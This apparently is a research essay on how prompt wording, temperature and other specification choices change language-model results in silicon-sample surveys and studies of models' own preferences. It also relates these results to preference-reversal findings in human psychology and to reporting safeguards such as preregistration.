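A few research teams have run hundreds of specifications on language models, but the largest of these studies concern silicon samples, in which models simulate human respondents. As of October 2026, no one seems to have run an exhaustive multiverse analysis of a model's own preferences. The closest studies either sample a small part of a large grid of specifications or vary only one or two decisions at a time.

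### Partial multiverses of a model's own attitudes

In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages. They also varied the introductory text, the wording and position of the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the answers. When no persona is assigned, these choices make 13,440 combinations. They ran 300 of these for each version of a model, spread across the full set.

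On average, most of the models leaned economically left and socially libertarian, as studies with a single prompt had already reported. Their exact positions were less stable. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and the wording of the instructions and the type of answer label also affected its position. The largest Gemma model answered about 70% of the propositions in the left or libertarian direction. The smallest did so for 50%, the same share as a model that ignored the propositions, so its position near the centre of the compass is not evidence of moderate views.

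At lower temperatures, the larger models' answers varied less when the same prompt was repeated but more between different prompts, so their positions were no more stable overall. This fits *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), which found that decoding settings had little influence on the scores and that prompt phrasing had more. A researcher who used one prompt at temperature 0 would see hardly any variation and could easily mistake that for a stable attitude.

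By Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard, some of the 300 configurations measure different things. One introductory text tells the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", which changes the task. Debevc and colleagues also used only the relative probabilities of the four permitted answers, which hides refusals.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* varied the task in which models made a choice. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, either when asked directly or while planning a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. The ratios between utilities were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio in one context was 2.47 times the ratio in another.

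I would treat the 2.47 as an upper estimate. It compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, and sampling noise alone will make the ratios differ. Ratios also become erratic when the underlying utility is close to zero. The video script requires the model to speak as the user, which arguably makes it a different question. The study tested paraphrases and temperatures in separate experiments, so the effect of changing both together is unknown from its results.

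Blumer and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues also ran partial multiverses.

### Simulating 85 people in 252 ways

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins began with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measures belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve. The other records gut feelings towards European-Americans and African-Americans, and its score is the difference between the two ratings. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26.

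Cummins then had language models answer both questionnaires in place of each person. Four models ran at low and high reasoning effort, and five others ran at four temperatures, for a total of 28 settings. Cummins tested each setting with every combination of three amounts of demographic detail (none, age and gender, or a full profile) and three ways of presenting the questions (all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time), which gave 252 configurations.

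Across the 232 configurations that produced a usable result, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher who ran only one configuration could have reported a strong positive link, no link or a negative one. The average correlation was 0.21, close to the human figure.

Most of the unusable configurations ran at temperature 0 without demographic detail. All 85 prompts were then the same, so the model gave 85 identical answers and there was no variation to correlate.

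The configuration closest to the human result used GPT-3.5 with a full profile, one question at a time, at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| *Human data* | *0.26* |

Some of this erratic pattern may be noise. Each configuration ran once, and a correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11, so two independent runs could easily differ by 0.15. The drop from 0.24 to −0.18 is probably too large to be noise, but the rise from 0.00 to 0.24 may be noise. Cummins also started from the most accurate configuration in the grid, so its neighbours were almost bound to look worse.

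However, sampling noise can't explain the range across the whole grid. Repeated runs at temperature 0 would be nearly identical, yet the correlations for the 31 usable configurations at that temperature ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, the two extremes of the full curve, with a standard deviation of 0.37. This makes sense if greedy decoding turns small differences between prompts into large differences between answers.

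### How good is half a human sample?

A human sample of this size is also imprecise. To allow for that, Cummins split the 85 people into random halves 1,000 times and compared the correlations in the two halves. The median gap was 0.24 between halves and 0.26 between a configuration and a human half, so a typical configuration predicted the result about as well as another 40 or so people would have.

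This result is less favorable to silicon samples than it sounds, because half of such a small human sample predicts the other half poorly. Suppose the correlation is 0.14 in one half and 0.38 in the other. Using one half to predict the other gives an error of 0.24, but guessing 0.26 for both gives an error of only 0.12 each. Any configuration whose correlation happens to be near the overall human value will therefore usually predict better than the human half, whether or not it simulates anyone well.

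The most successful configuration, which used GPT-5 nano, seems to have succeeded by chance. It beat the human half in 89% of the splits, although it had no demographic information and answered the two questionnaires in separate calls. If each call started afresh, only chance could have linked a simulated person's two scores. Of the 56 configurations with separate calls and no demographics, one or two should show a correlation above 0.2 by luck.

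The simulations also ranked people poorly. Cummins checked whether people who scored high on a questionnaire also had high simulated scores. For belief in a just world, the rank correlation was 0.40 in the best configuration and −0.24 in the worst. For gut feelings, it was only 0.22 in the best configuration. Full demographic profiles generally improved the ranking, but configurations that ranked people better on just-world belief were slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the questionnaires.

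### Rerunning a published result

For the second study, Cummins reran part of the silicon-sample paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had taken 12 facts about each respondent in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. The facts included age, church attendance, party and vote. They hid one fact at a time and had GPT-3 predict it from the rest. Then they measured how strongly each pair of variables was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the human data and in the data with predicted answers. The two sets of associations correlated at 0.72.

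Cummins tested 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. The configurations varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the prompt style, and whether the model received all the remaining facts or a shorter list without most of the political ones. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

Five of the ten best configurations used the shorter list, and the one that reached 0.84 ran at the highest temperature, 1.5. These results give little support for excluding either option from the multiverse as simply worse.

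Missing answers are a more serious problem. Only 53 of the 66 configurations gave enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to predict a person's age, gender or race. Even among those 53, as few as six respondents had a full set of answers. The highest correlation among configurations with at least 100 complete respondents was 0.78, so the 0.84 must have come from fewer than 100 of the 500 people. When Cummins left out age, gender and race, all 66 configurations were usable, and the range widened to 0.01–0.86.

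### Partisan differences on three questions

Crainic and colleagues simulated voters with six models and three questions from the 2024 ANES. ICML lists the study for 2026, but only the abstract seems to be public. The multiverse has 2,592 cells, which vary the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the background instructions, the temperature and the number of example answers in the prompt. The study used 600 specifications, probably a sample of those cells, though the abstract doesn't explain how the two numbers are related.

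The partisan difference went in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third. Crainic and colleagues compare these shares with a threshold of about 49%, obtained by shuffling the data. If that is the average share in shuffled data, it is a lenient benchmark, because dependent specifications tend to agree even without an effect, as in the résumé study. The abstract also reports p-values below .0001, which may come from a stricter test.

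On gun control, the framing of the question had the highest η² of the six decisions, 0.160. The choice of model was second at 0.065, so the six decisions, taken one at a time, account for at most about 48.5% of the variation. The rest must come from interactions between decisions and from noise, so fixing the framing alone wouldn't make the result stable. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

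The simulated partisan gaps were also too large. On items that Crainic and colleagues call well-posed, they were 1.71 to 2.17 times the human gaps. If real Democrats and Republicans differed by 30 percentage points, the simulated ones would differ by 51 to 65 points.

### Direction, size and fit

A finding can keep its direction across most specifications even if its size varies widely. Suppose Republicans' simulated opposition to gun control exceeds Democrats' by an average of 40 points across specifications, with a standard deviation of 24 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 95% of them will be positive, but the middle 90% will range from about 0 to 80 points. The claim that Republicans are more opposed would be fairly safe, but the size of the gap would depend almost entirely on the specification.

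Partisan differences are an easy case because they are large and widely discussed, so a prompt change has to shift the answers a lot to reverse them. The correlation of 0.26 between just-world belief and gut feelings was much weaker, and its sign changed between configurations. The 95% from Crainic and colleagues therefore doesn't indicate how often a subtle preference would keep its direction.

Fit to human data also depends on how researchers measure it. In the rerun of the study by Argyle and colleagues, the best configuration matched the human pattern of associations more closely than the original did, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.72. But its associations differed from the human ones by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 for the original. None of the 53 configurations had an average error below 0.08.

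Averaging over the whole curve reduces only errors that differ between specifications. It worked well for Cummins's first study, where the average correlation was 0.21 and the human correlation was 0.26. It wouldn't have corrected the partisan gaps, which were too large overall.

### What the proposed safeguards would prevent

Cummins recommends that researchers preregister the purpose of a silicon sample, the human data they will compare it with, the measure of success and, where possible, the list of specifications. Khan and colleagues have also called for preregistration. Preregistration would stop a researcher from running all 252 configurations and then deciding that the correlation mattered and the ranking of people did not.

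Preregistration protects less well in language model research than in research with human participants, though, because a researcher can try 50 prompts in an afternoon, register the most promising one and then run it again as if for the first time. An unregistered pilot with 50 groups of people would be slow, expensive and hard to hide. One partial remedy is to test the registered prompt on new questions that the researcher couldn't have used in the pilot.

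Validation on held-out human data would expose some of these lucky choices. Cummins tried it by choosing the best configuration on half of the people and testing it on the other half:

| | Result in the first half | Result in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires, 85 people | Correlation off by 0.003 | Correlation off by 0.381 |
| ANES associations, 500 people | Match of 0.877 | Match of 0.804 |

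In the smaller study, the apparently perfect configuration was useless on new people. The ANES configuration did much better, perhaps because the sample was larger, although that configuration had few complete respondents. Held-out validation also requires researchers to collect human data, which is the work silicon samples are supposed to save.

A good match on held-out data supports only claims about the quantity that the researcher checked. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared simulated respondents with a simpler method, in which the model estimated the percentage of the population that would choose each answer. The simpler method was closer to the published survey in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.27 percentage points, compared with 12.39 for the simulated respondents. So a panel may match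 published totals without simulating individuals any better than a single direct question would. Some models may also have seen the published tables in training. For three subgroups whose results were unpublished, neither method did better than repeating the national figures.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* examined whole sets of answers, measuring how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one. It compared six models with a crude baseline that drew every answer independently from the human percentages. This baseline has the right total for each question but ignores any connection between one person's answers. Under the main settings, all six models covered the real respondents less well than the baseline did, a problem that validating only the totals would have missed.

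A model's own preferences have no human benchmark to hold out. Researchers could instead choose a specification using some items and wordings and test it on others. This would show whether a preference extends to new cases, but not whether the procedure measures what it is meant to measure.

Disclosing every prompt tried, with its result, would address selective reporting more directly. Reviewers have started to look for this information. For each paper it covers, *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) records the prompt text and any justification for it, including descriptions of alternatives the researchers tried.

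Disclosure depends on researchers' honesty unless the software logs every call automatically. Disclosure also can't cover text that researchers don't control, such as the hidden instructions Won and colleagues encountered.

Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard. Their abstract doesn't list what the standard covers, but it presumably includes the six decisions they describe there as usually undisclosed: model, persona, framing, register, temperature and number of examples. If a study reported these, a critic could rerun it with one of them changed, as long as the model was still available. Reporting a single specification wouldn't make it any more representative of the others, though.

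The six decisions all concern elicitation, so a standard limited to them would omit how researchers parse replies and treat refusals, even though missing answers removed 13 of the 66 configurations from Cummins's main ANES analysis. Researchers could report the number of usable answers for each specification in one extra column.

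## What a stable or fragile curve says about the model

Suppose a model favours libraries over parks under half the wordings in a multiverse, and parks over libraries under the other half. Many readers would conclude that it has no real preference between them. Written out, the argument is:

1. A real preference gives the same answer to equivalent questions.
2. These questions are equivalent.
3. The model's answers to them differ.
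4. Therefore, the model has no real preference.

The questions may not be equivalent, for example if one adds a neutral option, and the answers may differ only because of sampling noise. If a researcher has dealt with both problems by using careful paraphrases and collecting thousands of replies to each, the argument depends on whether a real preference has to produce the same answer every time, and people often answer inconsistently.

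### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

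Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference doesn't explain this, because students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of their choice about the same whether they later reversed (an average of 3.10) or not (3.06), on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The stakes were imaginary, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 14 students who played for real money.

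*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a common check for carelessness, which is to compare how often people reverse in each direction. In the first experiment, students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. Those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. The long shot usually got the higher price whichever bet the student had chosen, which suggests that the pricing task favoured it.

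Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the $16 strongly influences the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) similarly attributed most reversals to the change of procedure, especially the overpricing of long shots, and found that intransitive preferences could not adequately explain them.

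In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the same options differently. One answer is that people often have no existing ranking to report, so they construct a preference as they answer, and the task influences it. If so, either a real preference can change with the question, or people have far fewer real preferences than they think.

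Other explanations are less radical. In *Preference Reversals* (2015), Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues found that people took longer to make choices that contradicted their own prices, and suggested a combination of imprecise preferences and overpricing. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that the reversals disappeared when the bets were made easier to compare with the prices, which suggests that people had a stable preference and the usual pricing task measured it badly. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) takes reversals as evidence that people have no settled ranking for some pairs. It cites a study in which 48% of people picked an option when they chose directly, but only 12% favoured it when asked to state what would make the alternative equally good.

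These results make it hard to insist that a real preference never changes with the question. They give the most support for saying a model has real preferences when it favours one option in choices and another in ratings, because choosing and rating are different tasks, much like choosing and pricing. The support is weaker for a model like Llama 2 7B, whose moral choices mostly reversed when "(A)" and "(B)" replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2".

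### Four explanations for a fragile curve

A fragile curve could come from a model with no preference, a weak preference, a preference that depends on context, or a stable preference that the study measured badly. The pattern of estimates gives some evidence about which explanation is more likely.

| Explanation | Pattern in the curve | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Estimates centre on zero after averaging over order and labels | A small improvement to either option decides the choice |
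| Weak preference | Estimates are small and mostly on one side of zero | The same wordings shift other comparisons by similar amounts without reversing them |
| Preference that depends on context | Estimates form separate groups that match a meaningful difference, such as the language | The groups reappear with new items and new paraphrases |
| Stable preference, measured badly | Most of the disagreement comes from one option, such as a particular parser | That option also fails on questions with known answers |

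A weak preference is easy to mistake for none because a change in wording can reverse it. Suppose one wording raises the log-odds of choosing the library by 0.5 and another lowers them by 0.5. If the model's underlying preference for the library is 0.3 on the same scale, it chooses the library 69% of the time under the first wording and 45% under the second. If the preference is 2, the same wordings give 92% and 82%, so the model favors the library under both.

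A small improvement to one option determines the choice only if the model values the two options equally. If it has no settled ranking of them, it might still choose either one.

The curve alone doesn't always show whether a preference depends on context or is stable but badly measured. If the results group by language, for example, the interpretation depends on whether the claim is about each language or about the model in general.

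### Stable answers without a preference

A model may give the same answer under every specification without having a preference, for example because all the specifications share a bias.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, with each set of options shown in two orders. At temperature 0, five small open models chose the first hotel listed 88–100% of the time. If Kireyev had always listed the same hotel first, these models would have seemed to prefer it strongly. Changing the temperature wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because four of the five still chose the first option 89–99% of the time at temperature 0.7. The fifth dropped to 52%, but its choices had very little to do with the hotels' price or quality.

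Agreement between models doesn't rule out a shared bias either. In one of the surveys that Doudkin simulated, five models played American respondents and ticked the life events that applied to them. None of the simulated people had married, had a child or been a victim of crime, although between 2.5% and 3.9% of the real respondents reported each of these. When the models gave a probability for each event instead, the average error fell for all five models. No event had an average of zero either, though that is almost automatic because a probability is rarely exactly zero. The models had agreed largely because they had answered in the same format.

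Training can also produce a stable answer. A model trained to reply "blue" when asked for its favourite colour will probably give that answer under every paraphrase and at every temperature. The answer behaves like a preference if the model also uses blue when it designs a poster and gives up other things to get it, but it is closer to a memorised line if the model says "blue" only when asked directly. A multiverse containing only direct questions would give the same curve in both cases.

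Nearly everything a language model does comes from training, so knowing that the answer came from training doesn't settle the matter. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-4o's 330 "no preference" answers about lives in different countries. Researchers need to check whether a stable answer predicts what the model does in cases the original questions didn't cover.

### Making the preferred option better

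If a model prefers a kayak to a $200 voucher, it should also prefer a better kayak to the voucher. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this kind of consistency with 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They made a seven-step "ladder" for each outcome, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it.

They compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, ten in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven versions of one outcome beat one comparison statement. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of strictly monotonic curves for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

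| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, which doesn't fit Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence increases with scale.

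When GPT-5.4 chose between two versions of the same outcome, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time, even without reasoning. Its choices became inconsistent when it compared those versions with something else.

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail this test, because fitting only requires numbers that reproduce those choices. If the model picks the kayak over the voucher, utilities of 1 for the kayak and 0 for the voucher will fit. If it then picks the voucher over a better kayak, a utility of −1 for the better kayak will fit too. The three numbers reproduce both choices, but they rank the better kayak below the ordinary one. The fit fails only if the model is also asked to choose between the two kayaks and picks the better one, because the three choices then form a cycle.

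The held-out accuracy in *Utility Engineering* wouldn't reveal this problem, because the outcomes in the pairs Mazeika and colleagues held out also appeared in the pairs they used for fitting.

### How strict the test is

A single drop is enough to fail a curve. For example, an outcome that wins all 20 trials at six steps but only 19 at a step in the middle has a failing curve. Across all 16 configurations that Ajayi and colleagues tested, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. But the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation on average, so many of the failures are probably small dips. Ajayi and colleagues also define a count of statistically significant reversals, which would help separate real dips from noise, but their results tables omit it.

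The test is lenient in another way, because a completely flat curve passes. If every version of an outcome beats the comparison statement 20 times out of 20, the curve passes even though making the outcome better or worse had no effect. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of curves, but only 58.0% showed a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

The ladders are another source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and GPT-5.5 audited them, with some human revision. One part of the audit checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of 146 ladders passed this check, while 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues kept the inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 are inconclusive on this point. Some neighbouring versions may also be so similar that a model hardly values one above the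 other, even if it can identify the better one when shown both.

Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on personal freedom and religion, and suggested that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but personal freedom has only three ladders and religion has only one. There is better support for the overall result that fitted utilities for a fixed list of outcomes poorly predict how a model will treat slightly different versions of those outcomes.

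### Direction, size and ordering

A preference study can report which option a model favours, how strongly it favours it, and how it compares with other models. A change of specification can change some of these and not others. Suppose a new answer format lowers every model's net preference by 0.3. Three models with net preferences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 move to 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2. The models stay in the same order, but two of them now favour the other option.

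Kireyev tested six models with four changes to the hotel prompt. From each model's choices, he estimated how much extra it would pay per night for one more point on a ten-point review score, at a typical rate of $250:

| Model | Original prompt | JSON data format | Price listed first | Booking for a client | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
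| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | Not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | No estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

The direction of the effects was the most stable result. Every model favoured better reviews under every prompt, and lower prices in every case except Phi-4 Mini with the JSON format, where price had almost no effect. This is reassuring but not surprising, since we would expect a booking agent to prefer cheaper hotels with better reviews.

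The dollar amounts varied much more. Phi-4 Mini's highest estimate was almost ten times its lowest. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* (2026) also found that paraphrasing a prompt could greatly change a model's estimated willingness to pay. Some of the variation in Kireyev's table comes from measuring a different quantity, because the client prompt told the model to book for a value-conscious customer. Oddly, that instruction raised the amount each of the six models would pay for a better review score.

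Kireyev reports that the ordering of the models held under every prompt. The evidence supports this well for the JSON format and for listing the price first, where the rank correlations with the original prompt were at least 0.94. When the models reasoned first, the correlation was 0.70 for the dollar amounts and 0.60 for sensitivity to price, and this test included only five models. Two random rankings of five models have a correlation of at least 0.60 about 18% of the time. Phi-4 Mini also fell from first place to third of the five, so a buyer who wanted the agent that puts the most weight on quality would choose a different model depending on whether it reasoned first. Changing the language also reordered the models in Won and colleagues' study.

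### The share of specifications in favour

The share of specifications that favour the library depends on which specifications the researcher listed, so a share of 80% does not mean there is an 80% chance that the model prefers libraries. Suppose three wordings favour the library and one favours the park, so the share is 75%. If the researcher adds three close paraphrases of the wording that favours the park, and they give the same result, the share falls to 43%. The paraphrases add very little evidence, because they were always likely to agree with the original wording.

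To calculate the probability that the claim is true, the researcher would also need to know how often a false claim produces such a one-sided curve. Suppose she initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that 60% of true claims would produce a curve in which at least 80% of specifications agree. If only 5% of false claims would do so, the claim now has a 92% chance of being true. If 30% of false claims would, perhaps because every specification reuses the same few towns, the same level of agreement implies only a 67% chance.

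If the researcher draws prompts at random from a defined population, the share of prompts that favour the library estimates how often a new prompt from that population will favour it. However, those answers could still come from a shared bias.

A share near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is evenly balanced. Half the results could come from forced choices that all clearly favour the library, and the other half from neutral versions that all show no lean.
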